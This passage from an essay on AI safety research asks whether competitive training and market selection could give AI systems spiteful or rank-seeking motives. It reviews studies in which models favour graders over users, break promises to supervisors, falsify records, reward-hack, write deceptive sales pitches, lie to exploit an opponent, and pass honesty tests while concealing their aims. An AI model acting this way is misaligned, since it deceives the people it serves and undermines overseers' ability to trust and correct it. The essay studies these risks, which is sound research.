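In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that evolution can produce deception without intent. But he argues that deception is currently a disadvantage for AI systems, because companies retrain models that show it. Retraining can only work against deception that the companies notice.

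### Selfish behaviour and real concern

Even if selection favours behaviour that helps an AI system spread, the system's motives need not be selfish. A mother who looks after her child helps spread her own genes, but her motive is care for the child. People tend to keep and copy AI systems that seem to care about them. A system that really did care could therefore spread because of it, and its kindness would increase its fitness in the biological sense.

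A system that pretended to care might do as well as one that did care, or better if it stopped pretending when nobody was watching. But pretending takes patience and an understanding of how people choose between systems. Developers might catch and remove an uncaring system before it had these abilities. A caring system can also compete hard when it needs to, for instance by securing its own position first and helping people later.

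The objection succeeds against the claim that selection alone makes selfish motives likely. It doesn't show that kind motives are likely, because, as in the behavioural selection model, selection can't distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour. The objection also applies only to how an AI treats the people who choose it, since a customer may like an assistant that treats her well and ruins a competitor's work.

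### Comparing the two processes

In nature, nobody sets the criterion of success, and where space or food is short, an organism succeeds by doing better than its competitors. A developer can instead use an absolute standard, such as the share of mathematics problems an agent solves, so there is less reason to expect spite-like traits from much of AI training. There is more reason to expect them when the developer rewards agents for beating each other, as in zero-sum self-play, which is closer to breeding fighting dogs.

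If the developer picks the wrong criterion, more search makes the result worse. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose members each choose one of two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. If the first action succeeds 70% of the time, the population grows fastest when 70% of its members choose it. Suppose agents generate variants of themselves and keep those that an evaluator prefers, but the evaluator favors an even split between the two actions. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the population then grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Generating more variants only brings it to the even split sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. A developer who wants useful work but scores agents by their wins could make the same kind of mistake.

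Evolution and AI training also differ in what they select. An animal that reproduces can pass on a whole set of drives that helped it survive. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". In reinforcement learning, an agent that loses a training game usually plays another. This makes a general drive to survive or dominate less likely than in animals. The difference is less reassuring about specific harmful habits, because a reward for relative performance can reinforce an act of sabotage immediately, even if the saboteur leaves no descendants. Population-based training does copy whole networks, so a harmful habit could also spread there because the network that has it is good at other things.

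Population size, by contrast, gives more reason to expect spite-like traits in AI training than in most animals, but only if the agents can affect each other. Most animals belong to large populations, whereas an agent's reward in training may depend on a single opponent or on three other attempts at the same task.

Evolution has also had far longer to work than AI training. Boudry thinks that a desire for dominance would need either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, which no current AI system has been through. But Lo and Zhao show that the number of generations matters less when individuals can learn. Under natural selection alone, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour is rare at first. If individuals learn and pass on their improvements, as AI systems can, the time needed to adapt no longer depends on how rare that behaviour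 was. The short duration of training is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI systems will develop elaborate new drives than that they will learn simple harmful habits.

Language models learn first from human text, which is full of envy, office politics and revenge. Boudry uses this to explain apparent deception without self-interest. In his view, a model trained on human writing will produce deceptive text when deception fits the story. But because the model can already imitate a jealous rival, selection doesn't have to create one from nothing. This is a reason to expect spite-like traits more in language models than in agents that begin with random parameters. Human text is also full of generosity and fair play, so a lot depends on which of these patterns later training rewards.

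### Competition in the market

Selection continues after training, but customers then do much of the choosing. AI systems compete for customers, and developers drop products that fail and copy those that succeed.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had an altered copy of the prompt from one of the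 five most profitable survivors.

An agent broke even in the first market if it was right 80% of the time, and in the second if it used no more than 100 tokens per answer. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second, where one evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator". When the researchers instead removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rules, so they could not have been strategising.

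Accuracy fell in the second market because this model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. The market didn't reward wrong answers themselves. In principle, a market could make AI systems more hostile to rivals in the same indirect way, if hostility was correlated with something customers pay for. The experiment couldn't test this because the agents couldn't affect each other.

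In real markets, developers also borrow from their competitors. Boudry and Friederich see this as a reason to think markets are less Darwinian, because it mixes lines of descent. But copying can also spread harm, as it did among the firms in Vega Redondo's model. Suppose one company's booking agent makes and cancels reservations to slow down its rivals' agents. This costs the company 1% of its sales and each rival 3%. If all the companies started with equal sales, this one is now ahead, and the others may copy its agent. They could avoid this if they understood why it was ahead, but that is harder when nobody fully understands how the agents work.

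Boudry and Friederich answer worries about markets with the example of aviation, which became safer under competition because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers fly on the planes they choose. When an AI agent harms a rival company, the agent's own customers may benefit, so customer choice offers much less protection. Regulation and lawsuits could still help.

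Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, add that even if AI companies select for docility, later users may select for virality, evasion of filters or the ability to attack. Boudry answers that people with varied tastes produce varied breeds, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will seek dominance. This is a good point where tastes vary, but companies competing for the same customers all want to win.

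### Systems that copy themselves

All of them agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", that is, reproduced without human control. Boudry gives the example of Tierra, a sealed digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, deception and arms races evolved there without anyone selecting for them. Programs could benefit from harming others in such a world, because resources are limited and programs can interfere with one another.

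Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry notes that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, human-made programming tests largely determine which agents have descendants. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators still need a measurable way to tell when an AI system has become able to evolve.

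## Would an agent trained by competition want rank for its own sake?

An agent's record of winning thousands of training games doesn't show what it wants, if it wants anything. Similarly, selection can't distinguish between two inherited preferences that lead to the same behaviour (Alger and colleagues, Proposition 1). The best one can do is list the motives that fit the record and look for a situation in which they would lead to different choices.

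### Six motives and one winning record

An agent that learned to negotiate in trading games won by whoever gains more could have any of several goals. It may only want to play that game well. It may want reward, or want developers to select it for use. It may want to outrank whoever it meets, or want others to do badly. Or it may have some unrelated goal, such as influence over future AI systems, and try to win because developers deploy winners.

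After training, the agent meets three new situations in which nobody keeps score. In the first, it works alone. In the second, it has as many points as another agent, and a trade would give it 5 more and the other agent 8 more. In the third, it can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of another agent's points. The two will never meet again and nobody will find out, so doing the harm would bring no later advantage.

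| What the agent wants | No rival present | A trade worth 5 to it and 8 to the other | Giving up 1 point to destroy 5 of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| To play the trading game well | Has no aim, unless the work resembles the game | Refuses if it treats the trade as part of the game | Does it if this looks like a move in the game |
| To earn reward | Does what it thinks a grader would score highly | Accepts, unless it thinks a grader rewards the lead | Declines, unless it expects reward for the harm |
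| To get selected | Does what would make developers keep it | Accepts if developers would approve | Declines |
| To outrank others | Has little reason to try, or looks for someone to compare itself with | Refuses, because it would end up 3 behind | Does it if this would put it ahead |
| To make others worse off | Has nobody to harm | Accepts only if its own gain outweighs its dislike of the other's | Does it if it values the damage at more than 1 point |
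| Something unrelated | Pursues that goal, or power that would help with it | Accepts if the goods are useful | Declines |

The last column gives the most useful test, because an agent that gives up points to do harm there gets nothing for it in reward, selection or resources. Changing the starting scores then separates rank-seeking from spite. Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to make the other lose 5. If it starts behind, 10 to 13, this puts it ahead, 9 to 8, so a rank-seeker and a spiteful agent might both do it. If it starts ahead, 13 to 10, a rank-seeker keeps its point because it is already winning, while a spiteful agent still does the harm.

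An experimenter could test whether an agent only wants to play the trading game well by offering it the same choice in an unfamiliar form, with computing time in place of wheat and wood. A motive tied to the game should disappear in the new form.

All of this assumes the agent believes its choice will have no consequences. An agent that suspects a hidden grader may decline to please the grader, whatever else it wants.

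### Four routes to a spiteful goal

In 2023 Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk described four ways in which training might produce spite.

The first is commitment. Rivals give way to an agent if they know it values their losses, as the self-interested fisher did on Alger's lake. This works only if rivals can tell what the agent wants, and if one player's boldness makes boldness less worthwhile for the other, as in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

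Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. If developers keep only the highest scorer in a group, an agent that values the others' losses will do well without having to work out that those losses help it.

A third possibility is imitation. Models learn from people, who often retaliate even when it does them no good. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain means a loss for the other, and a model could learn to act on the same mistake.

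The last route is faulty generalisation, in which an agent learns to do harm in some circumstances and then does it in others. Revenge probably evolved in humans as a deterrent, yet players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again. Training also doesn't correct the severity of a punishment that never happens, as when two agents cooperate because each would punish a betrayal for ever.

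Whether spite lasts depends on how motives form. In one account, which researchers call high *path dependence*, an agent picks up rough motives early in training, and these later settle into a coherent goal. By then the agent understands training well enough to behave as its developers wish, so training doesn't change the goal. In the other, called low path dependence, early motives don't matter because the finished agent depends only on what the training objective rewards and which solutions the network learns most readily.

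The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses the two pictures in general terms. The rough conditions below apply them to each route and are inferred from its account.

| Route | If early motives persist | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The agent meets rivals who recognise its spite and give way, before its goals settle | Spite still pays against the rivals it faces at the end of training |
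| Direct proxy | Harm brings reward early on, and a liking for harm becomes part of the settled goal | The final objective itself rewards others' losses, and the agent adopts that objective as its own |
| Imitation | Later training fails to remove what the model learned from vengeful people | Vengeful behaviour still fits the final objective |
| Faulty generalisation | A narrow harmful response grows into a wider goal before the goal settles | The network finds the wider goal easier to learn than the narrow response |

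If early motives persist, the order of training matters a great deal. A model trained on zero-sum games for its first months might still want others to lose after years of cooperative work, because it would behave well during that work whatever its motives.

The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions concern for status only briefly, but the routes it describes to spite seem to fit rank-seeking at least as well. When training rewards winning, an agent earns the reward by being ahead, and harming a rival is only one way to get ahead. Human writing contains plenty of status-seeking for an agent to imitate. A visible wish to be ahead can also work as a commitment, as it did for the players in Koçkesen and colleagues' models.

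### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, offers a more general way to compare motives. It treats an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions. One example, from the researcher Alex Turner, is a pattern that makes a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the AI's actions, and reinforcement learning increases the influence of patterns that produce rewarded actions.

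Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that judges the work. Its main chain runs roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run consequences

Each motive aims at some point in the chain, and three families qualify as maximally fit. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* want a long-run consequence, such as power or a vast number of paperclips, and need influence in deployment to get it. *Kludges* combine several motives that aim at earlier points, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, and together these motives earn as much reward as a single-minded reward-seeker would.

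Training can also strengthen a motive whose goal has no effect on training. Suppose an agent wants a high number in a log file that merely records its reward. If it raises the number by passing more tests, its reward rises too, and training strengthens the motive. But if it learns to edit the file, it can raise the number without earning more reward, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. A motive's fitness can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

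The essay doesn't apply the graph to contests, but the extension is simple. In a trading game that rewards only the winner, the chain becomes

actions → own gain and rival's gain → winning → reward → influence in deployment

Rank-seeking aims at winning, so selection favours it as much as reward-seeking as long as every win brings reward. Spite aims to reduce the rival's payoff, which matches winning less closely. An agent that puts a weight of −½ on its rival's payoff would accept a trade worth 5 to itself and 8 to its rival, because 5 − 4 is more than zero, and would lose a game it could have drawn by refusing. Only a weight of −1 makes the agent value its lead and nothing else, although in a zero-sum game any negative weight would lead to the same choices. Contests in which both sides can gain should therefore favour a wish to be ahead over most degrees of spite.

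### What decides between equally fit motives

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior view of how likely each possibility is and adjusts it to the evidence. In their method, fitness is the evidence. The prior matters a lot because many motives are equally fit and training rarely produces the fittest possible behaviour.

Some of the considerations they list favour general motives. One rule that covers every situation may take fewer parameters than many separate rules. Speed favours narrower motives, because a habit tailored to one situation needs less reasoning. If training selects among fit motives more or less at random, scheming is also more likely because a great many possible long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme.

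An agent could come to want rank for its own sake because an instrumental goal can turn into a terminal one. A schemer that never has to do anything in training except earn reward might lose the unused part of its reasoning and end up simply wanting reward. Similarly, suppose an agent wants to win only because winning brings reward. If every win in training brings reward, checking whether a win will be rewarded never changes what the agent does. Training does nothing to maintain that check, so the agent could lose it and end up simply wanting to win.

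This argument is speculative and, taken further, proves too much. If an agent already has a reliable habit for every position in a game, wanting to win also has no effect on how it plays, so the same reasoning could predict that the desire to win will fade and leave only the habits.

### Fitness-seekers and the missing category

In January 2026 Mallen looked more closely at the first of the three families. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several goals that would usually produce the same behaviour in training. One AI might want reward on the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Another might choose each action for the return on that action alone, which is

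*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t* and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end, in which case these two AIs behave identically. A third AI might want to be the one that people use after training, even if it has to give up reward.

Developers could separate some of these with an "honest test", truthfully offering the AI high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward accepts, even though it knows that developers will then try to remove the tendency, while one that wants to stay in use refuses to avoid being detected. Mallen worries that developers who keep training against whatever these tests reveal may be left with AIs that know how to pass them.

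Neither essay treats a general wish to outrank others as a separate category. The closest is an appendix entry in *Fitness-Seekers* on "zero-sum reward" seekers, which want more reward than other attempts at the same or similar tasks. Mallen has in mind training methods such as GRPO, where an attempt would benefit from sabotaging the others if it could, and suggests that zero-sum reward seekers might be less likely to collude with each other.

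An AI might want rank only among its own copies. When the attempts are separate, it can satisfy this wish only by earning more reward, so training would favor the motive as much as plain reward-seeking, even on mathematics problems. But the motive seems less natural to learn, because the AI would have to think about rival attempts it never sees. An AI with this motive also need not care whether it does better than another company's assistant, whereas an AI that wanted rank in general would care and would know who its rivals were.

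### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

These arguments assume that reinforcement learning can give a model a general aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for the aim of getting reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

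They changed models' beliefs in three steps:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. For instance, the grader might like single quotation marks and the leadership double ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model under test on these documents.
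2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each used single quotation marks.

The basic measure is

rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the leadership prefers it.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described what the grader and the leadership liked, but never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't produce the gap by imitating examples.

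The opposing preferences are essential because, in early trials where the documents described only one party, models inferred that the others probably agreed. A model that wrote in the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models tended to recognise this as a test. One model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward it for that.

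To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. This may be partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

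They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the leadership or an invented European law as training went on. When the documents set two of these alternatives to the grader against each other, how much the model favored one over the other changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others.

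A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

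Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. A separate task, in which the model had to falsify records to avoid bad consequences, showed a similar pattern.

Models that had learned to cheat on tests also favoured the grader more. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before such training and 15 after.

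This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen an aim that carries over between tasks, though it may not always do so. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The replication was a short-course project on a different model, so it is a stronger reason to doubt that the o3 result generalises than to doubt the result itself.

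The method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. It provides little evidence about rivalry, because the models tested almost certainly had no training with other agents, as Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study, notes.

Researchers could adapt the design to test for rank-seeking by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward finishing ahead of other agents, and another copy that graders reward the group's total output. A model that seeks only reward should hinder its rivals only if it was taught the first belief, while one that wants rank for its own sake should hinder them in both cases.

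### Why varied training favours general strategies

The o3 model was trained on many kinds of task, and this variety may have strengthened its focus on the grader. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model from March 2026, shows how that could happen. In it, some attempts at a task involve reasoning about reward, and if those attempts do better, such reasoning becomes more common. But its advantage shrinks as the AI gets better at each task without it, so reward-seeking has to spread before ordinary skill catches up.

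Variety helps because what the AI learns on one task can transfer to others. A simplified version of the model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that 1% of attempts involve reasoning about reward at the start, and that training on a single task multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.65 before its advantage disappears. The share rises only to 1.6%. Now suppose that there are 100 tasks, and that each passes on a tenth of its effect to every other. The push towards reward-seeking is then

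1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9

times as strong. The odds increase by a factor of 1.65 to the power of 10.9, or about 230, and the share reaches 70%. Habits that work on only one task get no such help.

In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at first, provided that reasoning about reward brings an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills do. Otherwise the AI can reach high reward without such reasoning and, in the extreme case, could memorise a good action for every situation in training. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve the attempts that do involve such thinking.

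*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

A trait may also spread because it happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which Frank applied to learning in general, to track features inside a language model as it learns school mathematics through GRPO. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection then moved it. The features soon levelled off, while the model's answers kept improving. By the same logic, competitive thinking could become more common in a model simply because its winning attempts contained more of it.

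### When rank-seeking would be the general strategy

None of these studies models rank-seeking, so this paragraph is an inference from them. Bargaining, poker and war games call for different skills, but trying to finish ahead helps in all of them. If training consisted mostly of contests, a wish to be ahead would transfer as widely as a wish for reward. It might even be easier to learn, because players can often see who is ahead but usually can't see the grader. An agent that starts from random parameters may not know that a grader exists.

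Tasks without rivals would weaken this advantage because rank-seeking doesn't help on them. In the simplified calculation, a tendency that starts in 1% of attempts and helps only in contests would reach 70% of attempts at contests if all 100 tasks were contests, about 16% if half were, and 2.5% if only ten were. Reward-seeking, which helps on every task, would reach 70% in each case. The exact figures depend on the assumed numbers, but if only contests reinforce rank-seeking, it should become less common as contests make up a smaller share of the tasks.

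Tasks in which both sides can gain would do more. In the three-option example at the beginning, the rank-seeker hindered its rival and got 8 points when it could have had 10. If reward depends on the agent's own points, training on such tasks directly penalises rank-seeking.

A model could still learn to compete in contests and cooperate elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an experimental model that tries to get reward by cheating when it writes code but behaves well in conversation. A model with a similar split between contests and other work would have passed every test in training, and its behaviour in a new situation would depend on whether the situation resembled a contest or other work. An auction resembles a contest, but a shared research project could resemble either, especially if the agents can see each other's results.

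The order of training may matter too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how the traits a model brings to reinforcement learning affect the result. It describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a pattern the model already uses often has more chances to earn reward. If rank-seeking became common during early training on contests, cooperative tasks added later would have more of it to undo.

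### Habits without a goal

Some researchers doubt that training gives a model goals of this kind. They think reward "chisels" habits into a network, which need not represent reward or victory. When a robot gets reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever made it reach out when it saw the rubbish. This doesn't mean that the robot wants reward, or even a clean room.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the well-known example of an AI that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned a high score. It exploited its reward without any concept of what a reward was. Højmark and colleagues mention another well-known case, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin.

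An agent that wins trading games might be similar. It could have learned to open with a low offer, stall when the other side is impatient and turn down even splits near the end, all without tracking who is ahead. Early accidents could also determine its habits. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on and never tries it again, even though subtler cheating would have earned more reward. Likewise, an agent whose first attempts at sabotage failed might never discover that sabotage could win.

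Narrow habits alone don't easily explain the o3 results, because the late checkpoint changed its behaviour after reading about what the grader would score highly, without any new reward for doing so. But habits and general aims can coexist in one model, and the null result on Olmo 3 suggests that general aims don't always emerge. Habits are most likely to be enough to score well when training covers only a few games. As the variety grows, an agent that relies on habits will more often meet situations they don't cover, and training will favour the ability to work out what to do.

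The difference between wanting rank and having bargaining habits matters most in situations unlike those in training. An agent that wants rank can invent a new way to hold a rival back, and may accept a loss to use it. An agent with only bargaining habits might stall over a fair offer in a deal that resembles its training games, then share information freely with the other party in a task that doesn't trigger those habits.

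## What have experiments on language models found?

Researchers could most directly distinguish a wish for rank from a set of bargaining habits by training a model to win and then observing it where winning brings no benefit. Most published work reports only how models behave in the contests they trained for. Some of that behaviour is harmful, but much of it has little to do with rivals.

### Winning over an audience

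In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real US candidates and social media posts about news stories. The audience was another model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters.

The training had three steps:

1. The model writes two messages from the same source, such as a product description, and reasons before writing each one.
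2. The 20 characters read both messages, comment on them and each pick one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other message teaches it nothing.

El and Zou call this rejection fine-tuning. Their second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the characters' comments, so it can learn which parts of a pitch worked. They trained each model on 1,024 products, candidates or articles, then had it compete with its own untrained version on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o checked every message by answering a fixed question about it.

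El and Zou report in their abstract, which they kept for the 2026 ICML conference, that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons with the original. The increases in misconduct are relative changes in rates that were mostly low. Two of the three pairs of figures combine different training runs. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. The table groups the results by run.

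| Task and problem | Model and method | Comparisons won | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
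| | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

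The largest relative increase in misrepresentation was 57% for Qwen, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and it brought almost no extra sales. Llama's news posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, which doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

They also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a town. Populist language in speeches rose by 14% to 25% with this audience, compared with 6% to 13% with the first. The disinformation results replicated less well. The average change in the election task was zero, and three of the four social media runs produced less disinformation than before.

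The question used to detect disinformation is crude because it covers only whether a message contains a number that the source doesn't. In one example, the source said that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The original model's post gave no death toll, the post after rejection fine-tuning gave at least 78, and the post after text feedback gave 80. A model that learns to include more figures will make more mistakes of this kind even if it has not become more deceptive. Other cases are harder to excuse, such as a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material.

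### Did the models learn anything beyond what wins?

This training selects for relative performance, because the model learns only from the winning message in each pair. But the model has no access to the competing message, so it can't make its rival do worse. False claims hurt the customers instead. In the election task, both speeches in a training pair came from the same biography, so attacking the "radical progressive left" hurt neither contestant.

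The lying doesn't require a competitor either. Suppose customers buy a plain watch case 40% of the time and one described as soft silicone 45% of the time. A seller on a fixed commission has a reason to mention silicone, just as a seller trying to beat a colleague does. Competition may add to the pressure, since rejection fine-tuning discards an honest pitch that comes a close second. El and Zou can't say how much it adds, because they compare the trained models only with the originals, not with models trained on an absolute measure, such as whether a customer who sees one pitch buys the product.

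The experiment shows that this kind of training can make models less likely to follow an explicit instruction. The prompts told the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts, and in most runs the trained models broke that instruction more often. El and Zou conclude that current safeguards are fragile. That seems fair, although GPT-4o found no invented figures in at least 92% of the speeches and posts from every trained model. El and Zou also point out that real customers might be better informed than simulated ones and punish false claims.

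We can't infer a motive from these results. The experiments tested each trained model on new products and candidates, but only in the task it had trained on. A model that had only learned which phrases this audience likes would produce the same results.

### Greed without a relative reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) rewarded models only for their own points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families played against copies of themselves in three games of ten rounds each:

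- The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it.
- Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player.
- Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes coins worth 10 each to its holder, while the other player values them at 1. The players send one message each and then say how many coins they want.

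In Trust-and-Split, the players do best over many rounds if they reveal their hands truthfully and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, but the roles change from round to round, so each averages 50. If both demand everything and the game splits the coins evenly, one gets 50 and the other 5, an average of 27.5.

The trained models lost the cooperative habits they had picked up from human writing and earlier training, and ended up near the greedy outcome in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them cooperated to some extent at first, then cooperated less and less. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before their results collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models moved directly to greedy play. Models in Trust-and-Split typically told the truth about their hands and then asked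 for all the coins.

The reward didn't penalise an opponent's success. Piche and colleagues used a version of GRPO that compares a player's result with results from separate games, which the player couldn't affect. Each greedy move earned the player more points, given what the other player was doing. The models became greedy for the same reason that two copies of a profit-maximising firm overproduce in Schaffer's market.

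When Piche and colleagues changed the reward in Trust-and-Split to the two players' combined points, the same algorithm produced models that cooperated and got the highest possible score when they played each other, but greedy models could easily exploit them. The researchers also tried Advantage Alignment, a method that taught models to reciprocate.

Self-interest can explain the greedy behaviour, although an observer might mistake it for spite. A player with the losing hand who demands all the coins gains about 5 points while the partner loses about 50, and a purely self-interested player would do the same for those 5 points if it expected no retaliation. Every item in these games was worth at least 1 point to each player, so the models never had to choose whether to take something useless to them. An experimenter could separate greed from spite by making some coins worthless to one player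 and deducting a few points for claiming them, because a greedy player would leave those coins alone.

If a model trained on zero-sum games later takes everything in a game like this, we can't attribute its behaviour to the zero-sum reward, because rewarding it only for its own points could have had the same effect.

### An opponent that believes what it reads

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, a commercial model that did not learn during the experiment. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano. Qwen's score rose while GPT-5 nano's fell, and Qwen sometimes lied about who had the better hand. Models trained against copies of themselves had been honest about their hands, probably because lying gains nothing against a partner that demands every coin anyway. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

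*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated in ten games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. GPT-5 nano was one of the models that almost never cooperated, however its opponent behaved. Yet it was easy to exploit in Trust-and-Split, which suggests that a model's play in one social dilemma is a poor guide to its play in another.

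The 25 models varied widely. Anthropic's strongest models always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, but cooperated much less with one that never did. We can't infer the effects of competitive training from this variation, because the models differ in many other ways and their developers disclose little about how they trained them. A convincing test has to compare the same model before and after competitive training.

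### Can narrow training lead to wider misconduct?

Neither El and Zou nor Piche and colleagues checked whether their models behaved worse outside the training tasks. But El and Zou cite 2025 work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in other areas too.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar after reinforcement learning. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a program can exit with the code for "success" before any tests run. The researchers taught a model about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked.

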